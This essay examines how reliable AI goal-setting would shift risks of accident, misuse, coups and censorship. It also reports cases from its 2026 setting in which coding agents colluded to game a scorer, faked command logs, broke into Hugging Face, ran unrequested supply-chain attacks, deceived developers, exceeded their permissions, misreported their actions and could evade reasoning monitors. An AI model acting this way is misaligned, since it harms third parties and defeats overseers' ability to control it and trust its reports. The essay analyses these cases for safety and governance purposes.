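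The game supports part of the case for MAIM. A state left behind by a rival loses 68 points at the higher risk and 60 at the lower one, so its motive for sabotage hardly changes. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise expect rivals to intervene whether or not a state keeps control of its AI. But the lower risk makes the racing state harder to deter. Suppose successful sabotage stops a project early and its owner loses 20 points. If the chance of losing control is 10%, a 29% chance of sabotage is enough to deter racing, but if it is 1%, deterrence requires about a 48% chance.

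Governments might also respond differently to sabotage. A government that suspected its own project was dangerous might quietly accept the damage, but one confident in its control would see an attack on a valuable asset and would be more likely to retaliate. The saboteur would also find it harder to convince other countries that it had acted for everyone's safety.

Better goal-setting could help governments cooperate by making the AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues propose more dependable. An inspector that did exactly what both governments had agreed could examine secret work and report only violations. But both governments would need proof that it had been given the agreed goal, because the same technique would make a planted spy just as reliable.

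Nuclear history partly supports both sides of this argument. The bomb's owners could control it, and American proposals to put it under international control failed after 1945, partly because, as Robichaud notes, neither Truman nor Stalin saw it mainly as a common threat. Yet by 1965 the United States and the Soviet Union were working together to keep the bomb from other countries. They were much less successful at limiting their own arsenals, and still had 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended. If AI followed this pattern, great powers with AI systems they could control might cooperate to keep such systems from terrorists and smaller states while continuing to build stronger ones themselves.

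### The talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, began a small experiment in cooperation. Before a summit in Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). Officials had discussed threats including out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups (Arab48, *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق*, 2026). Both threats endanger both countries. Reliable goal-setting would reduce the danger from out-of-control agents but probably increase the danger from non-state cyberattacks.

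On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. China confirmed both the next day in nearly the same words, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House did not say who would run the channel or which incidents would require its use.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to handle events such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's computers in July, and Australia later said that one had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research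 organisation, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI.

Better goal-setting would make it harder for a government to convince a rival that a real accident was not an attack. Suppose 90 of every 100 cross-border incidents are accidents and 10 are attacks that someone ordered. If accidents became a hundred times rarer and the number of attacks stayed the same, about 92% of the remaining incidents would be attacks. Governments would have fewer accidents to report, and their rivals would be more likely to mistake a true report for a lie.

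The two countries went a little further in November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi had spoken of keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

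VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included the military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how anyone would check compliance. The agreement is also aimed mainly at systems that act without orders, so a general who ordered an obedient AI system to cripple another country's hospitals would not be violating it.

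The governments have shown no similar willingness to limit the strength of systems they can control. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American companies had to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The United States tightened its chip controls the week of the summit. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. On 30 September his defence secretary had announced a new military command for autonomous warfare.

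This pattern is weak evidence that rivals cooperate over AI that nobody controls and compete over AI that they do control. It is weak because the talks are only months old, both governments also wanted to preserve a trade truce, and promises that nobody can check are easy to make. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results in September might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

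The talks also suggest that there may be little cooperation for better goal-setting to undo. Fear of losing control has produced an alert channel and an unwritten promise, but no limit on how powerful either country's systems may become. Trump resisted new curbs even in September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. If that fear slows the race so little, removing it would probably reduce restraint less than the game suggests, and the lower risk of an accident would matter more. A shared fear of terrorists could then become the better basis for an agreement, as the shared fear of new nuclear states was in the 1960s.

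## Misuse by those who hold access by right

Security for model weights, chip controls and identity checks keep outsiders away from powerful AI systems, but they do not prevent misuse by a company head, general or president who already has the right to set a system's goals. They even make such people stronger, because a person who controls one of the few powerful systems has fewer rivals able to resist. Reliable goal-setting would add to this danger, since the system would do what that person wanted, even if that meant ending elections.

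### How AI could make a coup easier

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how one person or a small group could seize power using advanced AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think that heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

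As *AI-enabled coups* points out, even dictators still depend on soldiers to use force for them and civil servants to carry out their orders. If enough of these people refuse, a coup fails. AI systems that could do the same jobs would let the plotters go ahead despite a refusal.

Suppose a coup needs 20 key officers and officials, each with an 80% chance of agreeing to help. All 20 would agree only about 1% of the time. If AI systems could do 15 of the jobs, the plotters would need just five people, who would all agree about 33% of the time. These figures are hypothetical, and people don't decide independently, since many will join a coup they expect to succeed. But AI would not have to replace everyone to make a coup much easier.

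Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors. First, leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone. A defence minister might build thousands of AI systems that followed only his orders, whereas human staff might put the constitution first. Second, AI systems could have secret loyalties. An executive might train a model to serve him while it appeared to serve its official owner, and an army might then install it unknowingly. Third, a few senior people could get exclusive access to the most dangerous abilities and use them to gain power before anyone else could respond.

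Access control makes exclusive access more likely. OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-6 Astra helped keep the model's full hacking abilities from criminals, but because the company did not name its testers, the public could not tell who had access to them. A developer's own leaders may have an even larger advantage, because they can use a model before its release.

The interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three routes to power. Plotters could turn existing armed forces against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Chip controls might expose a private group building an army, but they would be little use against an elected leader, because the leader would be in charge of the officials enforcing them.

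Nobody has yet staged an AI-enabled coup, so the case for taking the risk seriously depends on predictions about future systems. That case is weakest where it assumes machines will replace soldiers, because this would require robots and drones as well as capable software. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* also argued on LessWrong that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power, because the plotters would have to trust the systems and could not easily use people to control them. Reliable goal-setting would remove this danger, and plotters would lose a good reason to hold back.

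### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) publicly disputed who may decide how an AI model is used. The department had used special versions of Anthropic's model, Claude, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

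In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that lawmakers had not written existing law with AI surveillance in mind.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, or the department would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. Hegseth also warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The department formally designated the company a supply chain risk in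 March, the first time it had done this to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, though she accepted that the department could choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by 2 to 1. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted the restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude as manipulation of the product, even if Anthropic meant well. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions"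 (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November. On 20 November, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which are broader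 limits than the two in the court record.

The government's side has a reasonable argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that an army can't base its plans on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses of its product. Nobody elected Amodei, and anyone who fears that heads of AI companies will become too powerful should also be uneasy about giving one of them a veto over the armed forces. But a promise to stay within the law protects the public only as well as the law does, and a leader who wanted to seize power might change the law or ignore it.

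Anthropic's veto was also weaker than it sounds. Lin found that its limits on the department were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor directly see how the department used Claude. Reliable goal-setting would make a developer's limits much stronger. The department could break a contract in secret, but if a model dependably refused to carry out mass surveillance, the department could not use it for that purpose unless someone retrained it. Governments would then have more reason to demand control of training.

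Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Yet Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its contracts with the department also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. If those terms work as OpenAI describes them, the department accepted similar limits from OpenAI while blacklisting Anthropic. The dispute may therefore have been as much about who decides which uses are allowed as about the uses themselves.

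### Alignment methods as tools of censorship

Holders can also misuse a model by changing the answers it gives millions of people. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that governments and companies are already using alignment methods for censorship and manipulation. A developer can filter the training data so that a model never learns about an event, train it to refuse certain questions, or add hidden instructions and filters that apply while it answers. Filtering the data has the deepest effect but requires retraining the model from scratch. Hidden instructions take little time or money to change, but they leave the model's knowledge intact.

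Many examples come from China, where a 2023 rule requires AI-generated content to follow "socialist core values". Chinese chatbots refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. The internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. *Financial Times* journalists watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of President Xi and then replace it with a refusal. Western models have also given censored answers when users wrote in simplified Chinese, because the text available for training reflects the government's influence. The models' developers may not have intended this.

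A company's owner can do much the same. Elon Musk publicly promised to fix answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot. Grok later promoted claims of a white genocide in South Africa, apparently because of a change to its hidden instructions. An instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also led it to praise Hitler.

Ball and Hackemann did no experiments and rely on press reports and earlier studies. The evidence that Chinese chatbots censor politics is strong, because several research teams have documented it. There is less evidence about how they do it. For example, nobody outside Yi-large's developer saw the filter that presumably removed the model's answer. The examples also don't show that better alignment methods produce more censorship, since a government can censor AI without them, as China already does by keeping Western models out.

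Grok's case suggests how reliable goal-setting could help a censor. The instruction was so crude that its results made news around the world. An owner with a precise method could change a model's answers on one subject without affecting the rest, and users would be much less likely to notice.

### One holder, five or ten thousand

Reducing the number of holders lowers the chance that one of them is malicious, but it also leaves fewer people able to stop a malicious one. The table compares these effects using hypothetical values. Suppose one holder in a hundred tries to seize power each year. The attempt has a 50% chance of success if nobody else has a comparable system, 5% if four others do, and one in a million if 9,999 others do. The last column covers destructive attacks and uses the first section's values, in which one holder in a thousand is malicious and succeeds 5% of the time, however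 many others have a system.

| Holders | Someone tries to seize power | Someone succeeds in seizing power | A destructive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 0.01% | 39% |

Five holders give the lowest combined risk, at about 0.28% a year. Rivals protect well against a would-be dictator, because he has to defeat them all, but poorly against someone who can release a pathogen without defeating anyone. With 10,000 holders, a dictatorship is therefore very unlikely, but some other kind of disaster is likely within two years.

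Whether five holders are safer than one depends on how well the other four resist when one makes an attempt. Five holders make about five times as many attempts, so resistance from rivals has to cut each attempt's chance of success about fivefold, from 50% to under 10%. A single holder could be safer if the rivals would be slow to notice an attempt or would rather share power with the winner.

The five holders also have to be independent. Five companies that a president can give orders to count as one holder if the president is the one seizing power. The Anthropic dispute shows how much pressure a government can put on a company that refuses it. If all five holders used copies of one model, they would also share any secret loyalty in it.

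Supporters of concentration can point out that with a single project, thieves have only one target and there are no rivals to race against or fear. Its owners could also build checks into it. Friederich proposes a public institution that no single operator can command, to get these benefits without creating a dictator. If such checks cut the yearly chance of an attempt from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, the combined risk with one holder would fall to about 0.055%, a fifth of the risk with five holders.

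The case for dispersal is that those checks might fail, leaving nobody outside the project able to resist. A dictator with obedient AI systems might never lose power, so the world could not learn from the mistake. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share their strongest systems with several parties. Ball and Hackemann want many competing models so that people can compare them and switch. Open release would disperse power furthest, but it could lead to the harm described in the table's last row if defences against destructive attacks are weak.

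A small number of independent holders looks like the better choice until someone shows that one institution can restrain its own leaders. Having several holders also requires less trust in any one of them. But if AI made destructive attacks much easier to carry out, even five holders might be too many. If each malicious holder had a 50% chance of success, the yearly risk of destruction with five holders would be 0.25%, as high as the risk of a dictatorship.

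### Checks on the people in charge

Besides wider sharing, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse and audit their systems for secret loyalties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

A government could start buying from several suppliers now. If an army used one company's model in its drones and another's in its communications, a secret loyalty in one model would not give whoever planted it control of both systems. Using several suppliers does little to stop a commander whom all the models obey openly.

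Published rules could deal with that commander. A developer might announce that its model will not help anyone take power illegally, including the company's own chief executive. Reliable goal-setting would make such a rule much more effective, because the model would dependably follow it. But a dishonest holder could publish one set of rules and train the model on another. Ball and Hackemann therefore want developers to show their alignment policies and training data at least to independent auditors. They also want standard tests for political bias and missing information that outsiders could run without the developer's help.

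Such tests could catch a model that censors everybody, but a secret loyalty may affect its behaviour only in rare circumstances. If the loyalty shows in one situation in a million and auditors try 100,000 at random, they have about a 10% chance of seeing it. If a secret phrase activates it, they will almost certainly miss it. Auditors would do better to examine the training data and the record of who changed what. Better goal-setting makes these checks more urgent, because someone who planted a loyalty could also rely on it to work.

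Dividing authority over training would make it harder to plant a loyalty in a model. A company could require people from several teams to approve any change to a model's goals, and have an outside body keep the records. This should work well against a rogue engineer, though it would slow urgent repairs. It would work less well against a chief executive who can dismiss all the approvers, so at least one of them should answer to someone else, such as a regulator.

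Laws can restrict a government in ways a company's rules can't. If Congress banned AI mass surveillance of Americans, no supplier would have to insist on the ban in a contract. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. But courts need time and don't always agree. Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March, a month after Hegseth's deadline, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation*. In April, the Washington court declined to suspend the other designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A coup could be over in less time than either court took. American law also leaves a gap for private owners. Ball and Hackemann think the constitution would probably stop the government from ordering censorship but might protect an owner who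 manipulates his own model.

A law can also fail because machines that obey the person breaking it have replaced the people meant to enforce it. Legislators could require military AI systems to refuse to take part in a coup, whoever gives the order. If goal-setting is reliable, this could restore some of the protection that soldiers now provide by refusing such orders. The systems would need a workable definition of a coup, and it is hard to write one that covers an elected leader who dismantles the courts one step at a time. Someone would also have to keep the authority to correct the definition, and a plotter would try to seize that authority first.

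## What technical alignment work remains necessary

A military AI system can refuse an order to join a coup only if its developers gave it a rule against doing so and it follows that rule under pressure. In 2026 the leading developers could not yet dependably make their systems follow such rules. OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July without being asked, and in September OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that did not reliably stay within its permissions. These cases are evidence about how soon goal-setting might become reliable and which alignment research would still matter afterwards.

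### What the agents in the July attack were after

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a particular flaw to break into a program and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may have no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and began leaving one another messages, which OpenAI had not intended. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from the unsolved 198.

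Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had learned how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they got the flag. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so they could make cheating look like honest work. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they got the flag, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

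OpenAI wanted the agents to exploit the flaw, but they instead tried to get a pass from a scorer they had partly imagined. They understood their limits, since METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and they tended to help their peers. The attack was therefore an accident caused by a wrong goal, and explaining the rules more clearly might not have prevented it.

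Training was part of the cause. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post showing a particular time on a test website. The website offered no way to set the time, so the agent took full control of the machine and changed the time, and the training process rewarded the result. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. The company had chosen the goal of finishing tasks within the rules, but it sometimes rewarded agents for finishing them by any means.

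Goals also spread from one agent to another. In an incident OpenAI recounts, an agent preparing to run code on Hugging Face's servers wrote that it should not harm real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Some agents ruined their chances on their own tasks to run risky experiments for the group. Others read the same messages, called the attack clearly unethical and left.

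Only a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in these tests took part in the attack, but most of the others never used the message board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, METR found that more than 90% joined in. Many of those agents were already trying to cheat, so they aren't representative. Even so, the overall rate was probably low more because few agents were exposed to the temptation than because agents resisted it.

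OpenAI calls the attack an outlier that required impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents. It also found that the models' tendency to break into systems during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software customers get. This is good evidence that ordinary use is much safer than the test. But if half of all runs went wrong without those protections, about one in 200 would still go wrong with them. Reliable goal-setting also has to cover unusual situations, and a company that runs millions of agents will encounter many of them.

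METR's investigators could not run the main model themselves, and they relied on AI agents that often made errors to read most of the transcripts. They also did not study whether the agents under investigation would have done worse things in other circumstances. But their findings fit a wider pattern. METR has recorded 44 cases in which large developers' agents went against what users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

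### Two opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of OpenAI staff's coding work, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But in one flagged case, Astra used a login it had found to read private messages, and in another it altered a script to get around a safeguard.

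On 28 September, AISI published results on how often models carried out supply-chain attacks in simulated hacking exercises. These attacks slip malicious code into software that other people install, and nobody had asked the models to attempt them. A pre-release version of Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive developers. In some runs it attacked even after AISI had told it that anything not listed as a target was off limits.

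AISI had switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra may have behaved differently because it could tell that the exercise was a simulation. Its higher rate could also partly reflect skill, since completing such an attack requires being good at hacking. But whatever its skill, Astra failed to follow instructions in the runs where it noted that an action was out of bounds and did it anyway.

OpenAI's and AISI's results can both be right, because they cover very different situations. If we loosely treat them as values of r, the chance that a system pursues the goal its holder set, r is about 0.9994 for office coding and 0.71 for AISI's exercises. With the first section's illustrative inputs, misuse would be the larger danger at 0.9994, but at 0.71 accident risk would be about 400 times misuse risk. A reliability figure for a model therefore means little without a description of the work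 it was measured on.

The problem extends beyond OpenAI's models. AISI reviewed 122 runs of another hacking exercise and found 19 actions beyond the permitted limits, spread over 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and Sol took two, both in one run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about 21%, therefore contained a violation. The agents had real internet access but hadn't been told exactly how they could use it. OpenAI reports that AISI considers this a possible cause. Some violations that seem to come from bad goals may therefore come from unclear instructions.

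OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it. The model was better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It sometimes continued without asking permission or turned to outside tools when that was unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it also described its own actions less accurately.

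Saachi Jain, who heads OpenAI's safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permissions while still letting it push through obstacles. Training an agent not to give up too early may well weaken its respect for limits, since both involve what it does when it gets stuck. OpenAI's tests found the decline before customers did, but the company still had to investigate the cause. A developer with a reliable method would know which change to the training had altered the model's goals.

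### Why some researchers are optimistic

Some researchers think alignment is proving easier than they feared. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

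One of their reasons is that models learn a lot about human values from the text they train on. In 2019, leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever understand those values. The July attack shows the limits of this reason, because the agents understood the rules well enough to write down that they were breaking them. Goal-setting is reliable only if a model pursues the goal it is given, and understanding the goal doesn't guarantee that.

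Garriga-Alonso's other reason has held up better. He argues that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, because models improve gradually and no single new model gains a decisive advantage. The July attack was such a failure. It did real damage, but OpenAI could study the transcripts and has since begun to reward agents for stopping when a task is broken.

Learning from failure works only while people can recognise a failure and recover from it. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who also took part in METR's investigation, expects many methods to fail once models are far more capable than people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible, but that companies would have to make their systems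 millions of times safer to reduce the risk to the level people accept from nuclear reactors.

### Which research would lose urgency

If developers did learn to set goals reliably, some alignment research would matter less and some would matter more.

| Kind of research | What it is for | Effect of reliable goal-setting |
|---|---|---|
| Producing intended goals | Training models to pursue the chosen goal within its limits | Less urgent once tests confirm success |
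| Containing faulty models | Limiting harm from a model whose goals may be wrong | Less urgent, though monitoring still helps against misuse |
| Verification | Finding out what goal a model has | Urgent until the success is proven, and needed for each new model |
| Resisting unauthorised steering | Stopping outsiders from changing what a model does | More urgent |
| Detecting planted goals | Finding goals that someone has hidden in a model | More urgent |
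| Specifying limits | Writing goals and permissions that mean what people intend | At least as urgent |

Most of the alignment work OpenAI announced after the attack belongs in the first row. OpenAI is building training tasks that reward agents for how they reach a result as well as for the result, and for asking questions when a task makes no sense. It also wants agents to stay within their original permissions during long tasks, even after they find a password or another agent tries to persuade them to go further. The premise assumes this work will succeed, so the least work would remain here. Until then, it is the most direct way to prevent another attack like the one in July.

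Researchers could safely cut back on technical alignment work only after someone had verified that AI goal-setting was reliable, which would take extensive testing. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs in a row without a failure. For a failure rate below one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million. Those runs would show only that the model is reliable in the situations tested. A model could get a perfect score on an office-coding test as large as OpenAI's and still attack when other agents urged it to.

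Models may also behave differently when they notice they are being tested, a problem called evaluation awareness. OpenAI lists this among the limitations of its Astra results. One remedy is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI believes its current monitors, which use AI to read this reasoning, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI also found that models like Astra could evade these monitors when testers instructed them to. It has seen no sign of models hiding secret reasoning inside ordinary text, so the danger may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning.

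The July agents also faked records of commands, which METR found in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%). The fakes were small trials meant to fool the automatic scorer, and in the cases METR examined, the agents never discussed deceiving people. Investigators understood the plan because the agents usually stated it openly in their written reasoning. A verification method that depends on such statements would fail against a model that had learned not to write down its plans.

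Research on overseeing systems that are smarter than people is also largely verification. In scalable oversight, people use weaker models they trust to help check a stronger one. Greenblatt told Transformer that basic versions had worked better than he expected, though researchers had put less effort into them than he had hoped. Reliable goal-setting would make it easier to build a dependable checker. But the check would be circular if the developer used the same unproven method to set the goals of both the checker and the model being checked.

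### Steering by outsiders, planted goals and poor instructions

Once a model reliably follows its goal, an attacker gains more by changing that goal. Changing it can take very little, as when an agent accepted "GO" from a stranger on a board. A criminal who could post there might have directed hundreds of agents the same way. OpenAI is therefore training its agents to distrust instructions from anyone without authority over them.

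The most useful research would make models harder for attackers to steer but no harder for their builders. Hoscilowicz discusses one approach, unlearning, in which developers remove a dangerous ability from a finished model so that no instruction can bring it out. If developers could make the removal last, unlearning would, like tamper-resistant training, still protect against misuse of a model whose weights had leaked.

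A planted goal is harder to find than the agents' behaviour in July, when they left tens of thousands of messages and crashed one of OpenAI's own systems. A secret loyalty may show only in rare circumstances, so auditors will need methods that work on a model with no visible faults.

Researchers can practise on "model organisms", models that they deliberately give a known flaw. One team could plant a goal and another could try to find it, to measure how often the search succeeds. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic told Transformer that such models give researchers a testing ground for improving their methods. Planted goals may be easier to find than goals hidden by a skilled saboteur, so a high success rate would be encouraging but not conclusive.

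Even a perfectly obedient agent needs adequate instructions. In AISI's exercise with internet access, a human contractor might have asked before interacting with an outside system. A system that pursued exactly the goal it received would do whatever the wording allowed, so careless wording would cause a larger share of failures. Work on writing limits and teaching agents when to ask would remain useful.

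### Problems that alignment leaves to governance

In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) described four ways in which efforts to improve alignment could make the world more dangerous. They strongly favoured such efforts and wanted governments and foundations to avoid these side effects. Reliable goal-setting would affect each of the four differently.

One risk is that people who hear that a model is aligned may drop other precautions, even if the alignment method will fail on stronger models. OpenAI's favourable results for Astra could have had this effect if AISI had not tested the model in harsher conditions. Guest and colleagues recommend outside audits and keeping the ability to withdraw a model after release, which a developer loses when it publishes the weights.

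They also warn of a dangerous valley between unreliable and reliable models. A very unreliable model is useless, so nobody releases it, and a fully reliable one causes few accidents. In between, a model can be profitable for its developer but too risky for everyone else, because the developer keeps the profits and bears only part of the harm. GPT-6.1 Astra was probably in this valley. OpenAI held it back, but a competitor with less money or more tolerance for risk might have released it. Reliable goal-setting would get developers out of the valley for accidents, but partial progress could leave more of them in it.

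A third problem is that alignment work can speed up the development of more dangerous models, through both technical insights and the commercial success that Nielsen describes. Reliable goal-setting would probably make this worse. It would remove one of the main reasons customers hesitate to give agents important work, and some of the extra revenue would pay for stronger models.

The last is the "bad principal" problem, in which the person a system obeys wants to misuse it. Guest and colleagues cite an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to refuse harmful requests. When a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and gave names. Guest and colleagues propose remedies outside alignment research: keeping malicious actors away from large computing clusters, limiting the open release of the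 most powerful models, punishing misuse and strengthening society's defences.

Guest and colleagues also advise public funders to support research that reduces risk more than it increases usefulness, because companies already pay for usefulness. This fits the sorting above, since companies will pay for much of the work on producing intended goals but have less reason to fund outsiders who might find a planted goal or show that a profitable model is unreliable. Such checks are expensive. METR estimated that its six-day investigation used about $400,000 of computing on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free.

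### Dividing effort under uncertainty

Planners have to divide money between alignment and access control before they know whether goal-setting will become reliable. A calculation with illustrative values shows what the choice depends on. Let P be the chance that goal-setting proves reliable. Suppose accidents carry a 20% risk of catastrophe if it does not and no risk if it does, while misuse carries a 5% risk either way. A unit of alignment effort removes a tenth of the accident risk. A unit of access control removes a tenth of the misuse risk and, by keeping careless people out, 3% of the accident risk. In percentage points, the first unit of each then removes:

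- alignment: 2 × (1 − P)
- access control: 0.5 + 0.6 × (1 − P)

The two are equal when 1 − P = 0.5 / 1.4, so P is about 0.64. Above that, access control is the better use of the next unit. The last column of the table gives the best split of ten units if each one removes the same share of the remaining risk.

| P | First unit of alignment removes | First unit of access control removes | Best split of ten units |
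|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 points | 0.98 points | 9 alignment, 1 access control |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 6 alignment, 4 access control |
| 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 4 alignment, 6 access control |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 1 alignment, 9 access control |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 10 access control |

When P is in the middle of its range, missing the best split raises the total risk only slightly. At P = 0.5, the best split lowers the total risk from 15% to 8.0%, while putting all ten units into alignment lowers it to 8.5% and putting them all into access control lowers it to 9.1%. After the events of 2026, a planner would need strong reasons to put P above 0.64, so on these assumptions alignment still deserves slightly more than half of the effort.

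The crossing point is sensitive to the inputs, however.

| Change in the assumptions | Access control becomes better above |
|---|---|
| Accident risk is 40% instead of 20% | P = 0.82 |
| Accident risk is 10% | P = 0.29 |
| Misuse risk is 10% instead of 5% | P = 0.29 |
| Misuse risk is 5% if goal-setting is unreliable and 10% if it is reliable | P = 0.47 |
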